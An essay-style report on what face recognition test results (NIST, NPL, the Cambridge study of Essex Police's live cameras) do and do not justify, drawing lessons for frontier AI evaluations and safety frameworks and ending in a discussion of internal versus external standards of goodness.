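# Lessons from face recognition testing for the evaluation of frontier AI models

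## Face recognition tests, frontier model evaluations and the question that links them

Face recognition software compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Police forces, border agencies and phone makers use it, and the US government has run public tests of it since 2000. Testing of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is much more recent. The UK government began building its team for testing them in 2023. In both fields, people who want to put a system into use tend to cite its test results. Both fields therefore face the question of what passing a test shows about a system and what use of it, if any, anyone has permitted.

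Critics of these tests usually make one of two complaints, which are easily confused. Some think a test measures badly, perhaps because the photographs were too clean or the sample too small, and better testing can address that. Others would object even to a perfect test, because knowing how well software finds faces does not settle whether the police should be searching a crowd for them.

### How face recognition works

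Face recognition software finds a face in an image, turns it into a list of numbers (a template) and compares that template with another one to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches the match threshold, the software treats the two images as showing the same person. Grother (2026) points out in *Face Recognition*, a slide talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy.

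One-to-one verification checks a face against a single photograph. *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, Romine's 2020 testimony to Congress on behalf of NIST, gives unlocking a smartphone and checking a passport as everyday examples. One-to-many identification searches a database for any match. Someone unlocking a phone wants the match to succeed, but someone whose face goes into a database search may not know about the search.

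British police use the technology in three ways, which the Home Office sets out in *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). In retrospective use, they take an image from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera after an incident and compare it with photographs of people under arrest. Forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to Parliament's science office, POST. In live use, cameras in a public place scan passers-by against a watchlist, the set of faces the system searches for. A possible match produces an alert, and an officer on the street decides what to do. In the third use, an officer photographs someone they have already stopped, using a phone app. Live use is the most contested, and POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it as of March 2026.

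Live searches depend on the threshold more than retrospective ones do. In a retrospective search, an investigator can ask for the eight best candidates, however weak their scores, and take time to review them. Nobody can do that for every pedestrian on Oxford Street, so live systems need a threshold below which the software raises no alert.

### Two error rates and the setting that moves them

Testers describe a live system with two numbers. The true positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist who pass the camera and whom the system correctly flags. The false positive identification rate is the share of people *not* on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags. (Strictly, testers count passes in front of the camera, so a person who walks by ten times counts ten times.)

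The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives real values for both. The laboratory (NPL) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. During these, 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) walked past the cameras among the ordinary crowd, most of them about ten times. NPL first ran the video against a watchlist that included the volunteers, to see how often the software found them. It then ran the video against about 180,000 custody images that did not include them, to see how often the software wrongly matched them to somebody else. From those results it estimated the false positive rate for shorter watchlists.

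Suppose a force uses a watchlist of 18,000 faces, and that 100 people on the list and 40,000 people not on it walk past the cameras. The crowd is invented, though NPL's estimate for one of the Oxford Street days was 38,000. At NPL's rates, the force could expect roughly this:

| Match threshold | Listed people flagged, out of 100 | False alerts among the other 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94 | 48 |
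| 50 | 92 | 21 |
| 55 | 89 | 7 |
| 60 | 87 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 removes 46 false alerts but misses seven more people on the list. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who the seven are and what happens to a person after a false alert, and the software has no information about either. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the national guidance for forces, leaves the acceptable level of false alerts to the senior officer responsible for the deployment, but suggests a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for most situations. In this example, the rate at threshold 45 is slightly above that ceiling.

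A police force can also make its system less accurate for bystanders just by adding names to the watchlist. NPL assumed that, while false positives are rare, their rate grows in proportion to the length of the list, because each extra face is another chance of a mistaken match. The true positive rate hardly changes. With the same software and the same crowd, expanding the list from 18,000 faces to 180,000 would increase the false alerts at threshold 55 from seven to about 70.

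Even a judgement of fairness can depend on these settings. At threshold 50, NPL found a statistically significant difference in false positives between demographic groups, with the highest rate among Black women. It classed the software as not equitable with a watchlist of 18,000 and as equitable with one of 1,800, although the relative gap between the groups was the same in both cases. The shorter list brought the expected rate for Black women below 1 in 1,000, which NPL considered low enough that the difference would not matter much to the people affected. That rule may be sensible, but it depends on a judgement about consequences that NPL could not have made from the video alone.

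I would treat the false positive figures as rough anyway.

The false positive results at threshold 55 are based on seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks, all from three of the 401 volunteers. The true positive rate of 89 per cent is much more precise, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

### How developers test frontier models

A face recognition system has one task, whereas a frontier model has no fixed list of tasks. The same model might draft a contract and debug a payment system. Testers have two different reasons for sampling from what it can do.

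A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model, on which a higher score means better performance. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do or help with something seriously harmful, so a high score is a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. One method is to give novices a harmless simulation of part of a weapons project, let only some of them use the model, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

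Sometimes two evaluations use the same questions and differ only in how the score is interpreted. A company selling a model to laboratories would want a high score on LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, but the Frontier Model Forum also names it among the common benchmarks for comparing models' biological risk. "Passing" is an awkward word here because a face recognition vendor passes by showing that its software can do something, whereas an AI developer passes a dangerous-capability evaluation when testers fail to show that its model can.

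Developers tie these evaluations to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. Company policies set these thresholds. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Capability thresholds have little in common with the match threshold of a face recognition system, which a police force can change from one deployment to the next.

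Developers set out such lines in frontier safety frameworks, which are published statements of their thresholds, tests and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when evaluations take place, and nine give conditions for stopping a deployment. Eight give conditions for stopping development, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. These counts date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

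The threats that METR lists for the twelve developers do not include surveillance. They include discrimination for Cohere and NVIDIA, but most frameworks concentrate on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act or improve themselves without human control. Developers mostly deal with other objectionable uses in a separate acceptable-use policy, a contractual list of uses of the model that are forbidden or allowed only under certain conditions. Such a policy is one kind of use restriction, meaning any rule in law or contract that forbids certain uses of a system or sets conditions on them.

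### Who does the testing

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, tests face recognition algorithms that developers voluntarily submit. Its testing programme began in 2000 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test and now runs as the *Face Technology Evaluations*. NPL, the UK's national measurement institute, tests face recognition systems for British policing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models before and after release to inform governments about their risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST and works with developers on voluntary tests of their models. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures what AI systems can do on their own and introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023.

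None of these bodies tests everything that matters in use. NIST's face recognition benchmarks cover the algorithm, but a working system's performance also depends on cameras, lighting and a human operator. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes a 2022 trial by the US Department of Homeland Security in which about 97 per cent of errors came from the camera systems and 3 per cent from the matching algorithms. The College of Policing accordingly calls NIST's tests a good starting point and expects police forces to find out how their own systems perform.

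### Measuring, certifying and licensing

A driving test involves three distinct acts that are easy to confuse. One is measurement, when the examiner sits in the car and counts faults. In measurement, a tester observes performance under particular conditions and reports it, but the report alone doesn't oblige anyone to act.

If the faults are few enough, the candidate gets a pass certificate. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a system, or in this case a driver, meets a stated standard. Besides a measurement, it requires a written standard and someone accountable for the statement. Other people can then rely on the statement without repeating the test.

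A public authority issues a driving licence, and it also considers things the examiner didn't measure, such as age and medical fitness. The licence changes what the driver may lawfully do, and a court can take it away even from someone who drives very well. For AI systems, a deployment licence is permission to put a system into use, whether the law grants that permission or people assume it once the system has passed a test.

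A man who follows his former partner home every evening may hold a valid driving licence and commit no driving fault. No improvement to the driving test would have caught him, because the problem is the journey he makes rather than how he drives. Purpose-level review addresses this kind of problem by assessing whether a particular use, by a particular user against particular people, is permissible at all. Some licences include part of this review. Medicines regulators, for example, approve a drug for a stated condition, so the approval covers its intended purpose (the use for which a provider supplies a product, as stated in its documents).

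Evaluators can consider an AI system's purpose without questioning whether that purpose is acceptable. In *About Face*, a survey of more than 100 face datasets, Raji and Fried (2021) define an evaluation as any process for determining whether a technology suits its intended use in a specified context. A test that met this broad definition would be far better than a bare accuracy score, but it would still assess how well the system does its task while taking the task itself as given. Raji and Fried complain that developers have built software to predict "criminality" from a face, and that evaluators rarely questioned whether anyone should attempt this.

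The testing bodies are fairly careful to claim only the first of the three acts. Grother's slide on NIST's benchmarks lists certification and procurement with an exclamation mark before each, apparently the programmer's sign for "not". NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) states that naming a product does not imply recommendation or endorsement. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published under its earlier name, said the science was not yet mature enough for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

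People who use the results have more room to overstate them. In its factsheet, the Home Office addresses whether the courts had found live face recognition unlawful, partly by citing NPL's finding of no statistically significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity at the settings police use. That finding is relevant to equality law, one of the grounds on which the Court of Appeal had faulted South Wales Police, but not to privacy, which was another. On privacy, the Home Office relies on separate guidance about where police may use the technology and whom they may look for.

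Developers of frontier models often explicitly use test results to decide whether a model may be released. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments in which a developer compares a new model with an older one that it already considered safe enough to release, and treats consistently lower scores on biology benchmarks as evidence that the new model's risk is also acceptable. Under such a framework, the developer that wants to release the model also chooses the threshold, runs the test and makes the release decision.

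## How face recognition test results came to justify deployment

Police forces were citing face recognition tests before any AI developer had published a frontier safety framework. Essex Police, an English force, has released documents showing how it went from reviewing a supplier's test scores to deploying cameras on a high street, and what it did when better tests became available. The best-known face recognition scores come from NIST's benchmark in the United States.

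### What the NIST benchmark measures

NIST tests the submitted algorithms on its own collection of photographs. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) describes the collection as police mugshots plus webcam images from US service desks, with the webcam images making up 14 per cent. In the largest searches, the algorithm looks for one face among up to 12 million people.

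Canmetin and colleagues cite reported accuracy of up to 99.95 per cent for the best algorithms. More usefully, Policing Insight reports that the 16 leading algorithms each miss fewer than 1 per cent of the people they should find, with false positives held at 0.3 per cent. These figures don't apply to street cameras. A watchlist of 2,000 faces makes the search much easier than a gallery of millions does, but a pedestrian glancing down at a phone makes it much harder, and a police force can't tell from the NIST result which effect will be larger.

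A good score shows only that one version of an algorithm, at one threshold, made few errors on the test photographs. NIST doesn't claim otherwise. In its 2019 report, it states that naming a product doesn't imply endorsement or mean that the product is "necessarily the best available for the purpose".

Raji and Fried surveyed face datasets built between 1976 and 2019, and argue that political motives and the technology of the time shaped which photographs went into them. Mugshots suit a government agency that needs millions of labelled faces, but they are a poor substitute for images of shoppers in the rain.

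### From a score to a deployment

British equality law gives police forces a reason to collect face recognition test scores. Under the public sector equality duty, public bodies must consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages, so a force that wants to use face recognition needs some evidence about bias.

According to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), Essex Police got its evidence by asking its supplier what independent testing had taken place, because until very recently there was no nationally approved or mandatory test. Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, who wrote the assessment, also authorises the deployments.

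The supplier, Digital Barriers, uses an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight AI. During procurement, Essex received results for Corsight's algorithm from two US government tests in 2022, one by NIST and one by the Department of Homeland Security. Jennings reproduces NIST's figures for how often the algorithm mistook photographs of two different people for the same person. At a setting that produced 10 such errors per 10,000 comparisons for White men, there were 11 for Black women and 5 for White women. Jennings describes this gap of 6 in 10,000 as the smallest of any algorithm in the test. By the same figures, the error rate for Black women was more than double the rate for White women.

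That setting is also far too loose for police to use on the street. Essex's watchlists average about 2,000 faces. At 10 errors per 10,000 comparisons, an innocent passer-by would match about two people on the list on average, and the system would raise an alert for most of the crowd. Figures measured at that setting help buyers compare algorithms, but they are little use for predicting whom a camera in Southend will wrongly flag.

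Even the ranking is doubtful. *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* repeats Computer Weekly's May 2025 finding that NIST held no information to support Corsight's accuracy figures, or its claim to have more or less the least biased algorithm available. Someone may have derived the ranking from NIST's published tables, in which case it isn't NIST's own finding, yet Jennings still included it in February 2026.

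A police force can also cite a test result in public. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) evaluated the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. Sims quotes a police statement that welcomed the findings and said they helped to show that the use of face recognition was "fair, legitimate, ethical and proportionate". Error rates have some bearing on fairness, but not on whether scanning a crowd is proportionate.

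The Home Office also turned to test results after an earlier test had found bias. In October 2025, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reported demographic differences in the performance of an older algorithm from the company Cognitec. Forces across the UK had been using a biased algorithm to search the Police National Database, and the data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about this. The response was sensible. The Home Office said it had bought a new, independently tested algorithm that could run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and police leaders reissued guidance on manual checks.

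Legislators can write test scores into law. Since 2022, Virginia has allowed local police to use only face recognition algorithms that have achieved at least 98 per cent true positives in a NIST report, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The law also lists the purposes for which police may use them. NIST declines to call its results endorsements, but in Virginia they are now one of the legal conditions for police use.

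### Essex Police before the pause

Essex Police tried live face recognition in 2023. Its data ethics committee was broadly supportive but advised the force to be clear about the intended uses. In July 2024, two days of acceptance tests with police officers produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45. The force chose a stricter threshold of 55 and began regular deployments that August.

Essex Police's early impact assessment relied partly on a test of another company's software. The force had said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" so that false positive rates would be similar across demographic groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch traced that figure to the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of NEC's algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Match scores have no common unit, so results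 at 0.6 on NEC's scale don't show how Corsight's software, which Essex used, would perform at 0.6. Jennings accepts in the revised assessment that any threshold is specific to the software.

The first false alert came in Southend on 19 October 2024, when the cameras scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322. Officers approached the wrong person. The force blamed a low-resolution thumbnail image and had the software reconfigured to reject such images.

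It then reran the footage at threshold 40 and got nine alerts instead of five. The four extra people appeared to be on the watchlist, which suggests the live system had missed them. These numbers are far too small to estimate a rate, and the visual checks were inconclusive, but the result was an early sign that the system might be missing about half the watchlisted people who appeared on camera.

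Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reported one false match in 383,356 attempts by early 2025. The force's public figures didn't cover wanted people the system missed. A force can count false alerts because officers discover the mistake, but it normally can't know how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

In May 2025 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025), which accused the force of relying on "shaky evidence". The force replied that it had commissioned independent tests from NPL and the University of Cambridge.

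Three more false alerts followed in August 2025. One involved a tiny image file that the software should have rejected, and another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. In the third, on 26 August, the system matched a passer-by to a side-on photograph of a missing child with a score of 75.46. No false alert scored above 61 in NPL's test of the same company's software, but that test used front-facing, custody-style photographs. A force looking for a missing child may have to use whatever picture the family can provide.

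### The pause and the audit

Essex stopped deploying the system after 26 August, and its explanations differ. Jennings writes that the force paused because of the false alerts, and later in the same assessment that it paused to respond to the Cambridge findings. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a public summary of the test results, gives the Cambridge study as the reason. Both may have contributed. In either case, evidence that the system worked badly was enough to stop its use, which is a more modest role for testing than justifying deployment.

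The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, audited Essex Police in November 2025, when the cameras were already off. According to Biometric Update, the auditors found a reasonable level of assurance that live use complied with data protection law. Computer Weekly reports that the auditors also told the force to reduce the accuracy and bias risks before deploying again.

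That month the force also took the Cambridge results to its ethics committee, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The committee advised the force to use both studies and favour neither. This was difficult because the studies gave different figures for how often the system worked.

### Why NPL found 89 per cent and Cambridge 50.7

Both studies came out in March 2026. The National Physical Laboratory had replayed its 2022 street video from London and Cardiff through Corsight's software. The Cambridge team, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, tested the system while Essex police were using it. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

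At threshold 55, the software found 89.3 per cent of NPL's volunteers, but only 50.7 per cent of the people on Cambridge's watchlist. The US Homeland Security result that Essex received during procurement was higher than both:

| Test of Corsight's software | Conditions | People correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, 2022 | Organised trial with several camera systems | 99.8% |
| NPL, published 2026 | Recorded street video from 2022 | 89.3% |
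| Cambridge, February 2025 | Live police deployment | 50.7% |

The software version may have changed between tests, so the table isn't a controlled comparison. The two British studies both used a threshold of 55, so the threshold can't explain the gap between them. The length of the watchlist can't explain it either, because it hardly affects correct identification.

The most likely explanation is that NPL tested under easier conditions. It photographed each volunteer on the day of the walk, with a good camera and even lighting. It told volunteers to pass through the cameras' field of view, not to look down at their phones as they approached, and not to bunch into one large group. Every filming day was bright and sunny. Cambridge tested Essex's own cameras and settings on a street in February, and also examined what happened when something blocked the view of a face.

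NPL's own true positive rate varied with conditions, from 84 per cent on one Oxford Street day to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus. Even the lower figure is far above 50.7 per cent, so weather alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Camera placement, blocked faces and the software version all seem plausible causes, but it's unclear how much each contributed.

The studies also appear to disagree about bias, though perhaps less than the headlines implied. Cambridge found that the system correctly identified about 10 more Black people than White people in every 100, a statistically significant difference. NPL found 94 per cent for Black men and 86 per cent for White men, and classed the variation as not significant. That means chance could plausibly have produced a gap of this size among 51 Black men and 86 White men. It doesn't mean there was no gap. (More of NPL's Black volunteers also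 attended on the Piccadilly Circus day, when the system worked best, which accounts for part of the difference.)

Accounts of the Cambridge study conflict on false alerts. Jennings summarises it as finding no disparity in incorrect identification. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with one in four people in the sample, and that the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If each error had been equally likely to fall on anyone in the sample, four or more of the six would be Black about 4 per cent of the time. Six cases are too few to settle the matter, but they hardly support a claim that no disparity exists.

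### The restart

Cambridge had recommended a lower threshold, to identify more of the people on the list. Essex asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, who advised keeping it between 50 and 55. He thought moving to 51 would increase identifications by 1.7 per cent but might not be worth a 0.23 per cent rise in false alarms.

The second number applies only to NPL's run against 180,000 faces. Scaled by NPL's method to a watchlist of 2,000, it falls to about one extra false alert per 39,000 passers-by. There may be other reasons for caution, such as the demographic differences in false alerts at threshold 50. But with Essex's short watchlists, the case for a lower threshold looks much stronger than Taylor's comparison suggests.

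The force kept its threshold at 55. In its procedure, Essex Police (2026) requires a threshold that is ordinarily at or above the value "where no FRT System bias is detected". A weaker test makes this rule easier to meet. NPL considered its seven false alerts at 55 too few to reveal any demographic variation. A test with half as many volunteers would have been even less likely to detect bias, and the force would then have had more freedom to choose its threshold.

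Corsight AI (2026) was less cautious about the results, announcing on 23 March 2026 that NPL had "validated" its system and that the findings gave police "a reliable and defensible basis for deployment". It also claimed the highest identification performance in the evaluation, although NPL tested only Corsight's software. The announcement mentions a range of lighting conditions, but NPL described five sunny days.

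Corsight quoted the wrong false positive rate when it said its product comfortably beat police guidance. It gave 0.17 per cent, which would fail the guidance limit of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. Biometric Update gave a rate ten times lower, 0.017 per cent. Both figures are in NPL's report. NPL observed 0.17 per cent with the 180,000-face watchlist and estimated 0.017 per cent for a list of 18,000.

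Essex resumed deployments in April 2026.

### Gaps between tests and use elsewhere

Earlier trials in London had worse results. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials, in Soho, Romford and Stratford. The system produced 42 matches, of which the researchers could confirm only eight as correct. The Metropolitan Police attacked the findings, according to Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019), which described the review as commissioned by the force. The University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) called it independently funded.

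The false positive rate is the share of passers-by who trigger false alerts, so the figure of eight out of 42 alerts does not measure it. If 34,000 people had walked past the cameras, 34 false alerts would still have met today's guideline of 1 in 1,000. A force can therefore meet the guideline even when most of its alerts are wrong, provided that few of the people it wants walk past.

Canmetin and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute argue that benchmark scores mislead because the images are too clean, even the largest test galleries are too small, and the people in them don't represent those whom the police will scan. The Essex case strongly supports the first point. The second matters for companies that search hundreds of millions of faces on the internet, but not for a watchlist of 2,000. On the third, the researchers point out that NPL's test data under-represents teenagers and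 contains no children under 12. Essex's most puzzling false alert involved a photograph of a child, though a single case is weak evidence.

All three objections concern poor measurement. The Oxford researchers' proposed remedies include a clear, possibly legally binding, threshold for sufficient accuracy. That could prevent inaccurate systems from being used on the street, but it would also give a passing score more authority than it has now.

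A supplier and its customers sometimes use different settings. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software at its default threshold of 80 per cent and got 28 false matches with arrest photographs. Amazon objected that police should use 99 per cent. A sheriff's office in Oregon, one of Amazon's customers, then told reporters that it didn't use a threshold at all, so an error rate measured at 99 per cent didn't apply to its searches.

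Field trials can help with this, but they don't necessarily measure what matters either. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* summarises a study by Karen Yeung and her co-author Li, which included ten trials in London and 69 in South Wales. They argue that the trials neglected the technology's wider social effects, and that accurate matching isn't the same as an effective outcome. They also doubted that "trial" was the right word for the London trials, because the watchlists contained people the police actually wanted.

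According to Computer Weekly, Yeung and Li found no evidence for the Metropolitan Police's claim that the cameras reassured the public. They also criticised NPL's 2019 report for stating that the trials indicated the technology would help the force stop dangerous people. If their account is right, NPL went well beyond measurement in that report, and was much more careful not to do so in 2026.

### The police reply

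Police respond that the cameras now make very few mistakes and lead to important arrests. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the company's figures for the first 22 deployments after the restart. The system scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, none of them false matches, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests. Jennings counts 350 correct alerts, four false alerts and 120 arrests from the 2,586,230 faces Essex scanned before the pause. For London, Wilding and Booth cite a Home Office figure of more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, for crimes including rape and domestic abuse.

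Essex Police compares the system to an officer on a busy high street with a dossier of 1,000 photographs. The force thinks the officer would be slower and less reliable. A human still checks every system alert before anyone approaches the person flagged.

The reply is strong on false alerts. At the rate NPL estimated for a watchlist of 1,800, Essex should have had about 45 false alerts before the pause, but it recorded four. So NPL's test seems to have overestimated both the number of false alerts in Essex and how often the system would find the people it was looking for. This might be because the cameras often fail to get a usable view of a face, which would reduce both correct and false alerts. The comparison is rough, because one pedestrian may count as several "faces seen" and NPL's rate came from only three volunteers.

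The force's published numbers should be treated with caution. Its website gives 108,000 faces for 76 deployments, while Jennings gives more than 2.5 million for the same deployments. The website also equates a false alert risk of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one in 57,000, but 0.2 per cent is one in 500. It lists no incorrect alerts since the restart but does record one incorrect intervention.

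The arrest totals don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, or how many of the arrests officers would have made anyway. Corsight, citing the force's data, says officers could not have made the same 143 interventions by their previous methods. According to Big Brother Watch, the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments. Essex presents the cameras mainly as a way to find people, so this doesn't necessarily mean they failed, but it matters when weighing the benefits against a couple of million face scans.

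Essex had planned a broader review, and Jennings lists Fussey, who had observed the London trials, as the academic who would examine ethics, human rights compliance and governance. The February 2026 timetable gave dates for all the technical tests, but the entry for Fussey's assessment read "Date to be agreed".

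## What it means to judge a system on its own terms

The technical tests on Essex's timetable were meant to judge the same cameras as Fussey's undated review, but by a different standard. An internal standard concerns how well someone or something does a task, while an external standard concerns whether anyone should do it at all. Judging a system on its own terms means applying only the internal standard.

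A buyer choosing between two face recognition products needs to know how well each one matches faces. But people go wrong when they treat a product that is good at matching faces as good overall.

### Good of its kind

In *Good and Evil*, the philosopher Geach (1956) explained why that shortening fails. Some adjectives, such as "red", are predicative. "This is a red car" splits into "this is red" and "this is a car", which two people could establish separately. One might see the colour of a distant object, while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it's a car. Other adjectives, such as "big", are attributive, meaning that they depend on their noun, so a big flea is not a big animal.

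Geach argued that "good" is always attributive, meaning that its standard comes from the noun it describes. We can't establish that something is a good car by learning from one person that it's good and from another that it's a car. Someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for (it measures humidity) can't know what a good one would be like.

A good lock pick opens locks quickly without damaging them. It is just as good when a burglar uses it as when a locksmith uses it to help a tenant who has lost her keys, and no one could distinguish the two uses by testing the pick in a workshop. Geach similarly says that calling a man a good burglar does not commend him.

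Poison is a harder case because what counts as a good one depends on its use, which the word doesn't specify. A murderer would want one that is tasteless and has no antidote, while a pest controller would prefer a rat poison that tastes foul to children and has an antidote in case a dog eats it. Whoever designs a test therefore has to assume a purpose, and a reader who sees only the score may not notice the assumption. For example, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) writes that false alerts generally concern people more than missed identifications do. That is surely true of passers-by, but a person on the watchlist may prefer to be missed.

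External standards still have a place in Geach's account. A tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke isn't necessarily a good human act. To apply an external standard, we change the noun that "good" describes, so "Is this a good face matcher?" becomes "Is scanning this crowd a good thing for the police to do?"

Philosophers disagree about whether "good" and "bad" always need a noun. Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, points out that someone can think a nuclear missile is evil without thinking it is a defective missile, which suggests that "bad" sometimes stands alone. Danielsson has defended Geach's claim that the noun is always needed. The dispute can stay open here, because on either view a missile can be excellent of its kind without giving anyone a reason to have one.

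Pigden's own definition raises a more practical problem. He says a good X does, to a satisfactory degree, what Xs are required to do, and he allows some of those requirements to be moral. Someone could therefore say that a good *policing tool* must respect people's rights, even if a good *face matcher* need not. That usage is reasonable, but a face-matching test then covers only part of the standard for a policing tool. A police force that cites error rates to show that its use of cameras is "legitimate" is using a test of face matching to draw a conclusion about policing.

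### The mulching satire

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire written as a computer science case study, imagines a system that could pass every ethical check except whether it is acceptable to kill people. An invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns old people into food. Its algorithm uses social media and communications data to find people with few social connections, computer vision picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company asks researchers to make the algorithm fair, accountable and transparent.

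The researchers first test the algorithm for fairness. Using 900 photographs, they find that it selects 44.6 per cent of White cisgender men, 11.2 per cent of African-American cisgender women and at most 3.4 per cent of any transgender or non-binary group. The company gathers data on another 3,000 people and updates the model. The rate for every group is then between 41.2 and 56.9 per cent, which the researchers consider far fairer. The rate for White cisgender men is still 44.6 per cent. The gap has narrowed because the rate has risen for all 29 other groups, so the drones now collect many more people.

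For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to dispute the decision. Relatives then have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company offers them a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision and the person's score on each, and the public can try the model on a website.

Keyes and colleagues then object to their own method, saying that they treated the algorithm's faults as problems of implementation and ignored whether murdering old people might be wrong in principle.

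The satire refutes the claim that any system meeting the three requirements is ethical. One coherent counterexample is enough for that, even an imaginary one. But the satire doesn't show that any real system resembles mulching, or that fairness audits are useless when the purpose is acceptable. It also makes the external question very easy. Everybody agrees that the company shouldn't kill people, whereas people disagree about police cameras, and the satire offers no method for settling that disagreement.

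Defenders of the framework can also reasonably reply that the satire works best against a narrow version of accountability. The paper first defines an accountable system as one answerable to the people subject to it, but in practice the researchers narrow this to correcting failures and inaccuracies, so a person can appeal only on the ground that the algorithm made a mistake. Old people with real power to hold the company to account would presumably shut it down. The narrow version is still a fair target, though, because it is much easier to build into a product.

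A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), satirises research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make language models reflect the values of different communities. Its fictional company measures how closely the killing rate for each group, including "dissidents", matches the rate that the community prefers. The company also certifies models using a benchmark that "does not measure moral correctness; however, it is widely used".

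The sequel deals with an obvious response to the original, which is to add values to the test. The test would then score a model on how well it matches a community's preferences, and a model that perfectly matched a majority's wish to kill dissidents would get full marks. Hong and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't consider all alignment work evil, but that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough.

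### Hassein's case against better accuracy

Two years before the mulching satire, Hassein (2017) argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* that improving a real system could make things worse for the people it is used to watch. Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, was responding to research on software that often failed to detect Black people's faces. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, had spoken of wearing a white mask so that her own face recognition project would detect her. Hassein sympathised, but questioned whose interests a system would serve once it could reliably identify Black people.

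Hassein's argument depends on who controls the technology. Researchers at Georgetown University had found that half of American adults were in a police face recognition database. Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein regards the mission of the police as racist and expects no technology under their control to benefit Black people. If that's right, the software's failures give people some temporary protection, and fixing the failures removes it. Hassein would prefer to ban the police from using the technology.

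Anyone who rejects Hassein's premise about the police can reject the conclusion. A Black family that wants detectives to find a relative's killer, for example, may want the software to work as well as possible. The argument is also much stronger for missed matches than for false ones. Someone on a watchlist may well benefit when the software misses them, but mistaking a passer-by for someone on the list can lead the police to an innocent person, and Hassein's reasoning gives no reason to want more false matches.

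In the Cambridge study, the rate of correct identification was higher for Black people. On a benchmark, this would count as better performance for them, but in Hassein's view it means that Black people on the list bear more of the surveillance.

Correcting a bias also requires photographs of the people missing from the earlier data. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, describes an effort to collect face scans from Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta in return for five-dollar Starbucks gift cards. It questions whether researchers should gather more data about people who are already heavily surveilled.

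### The same scores with two watchlists

Suppose a police force can search for faces on either of two watchlists, one of wanted violent offenders and the other of people who attended a lawful protest. The worry about protesters is plausible. According to the AI Now Institute (2023), Ed Bridges, who brought a legal challenge over police face recognition, believes that cameras scanned him at a peaceful protest against the arms trade.

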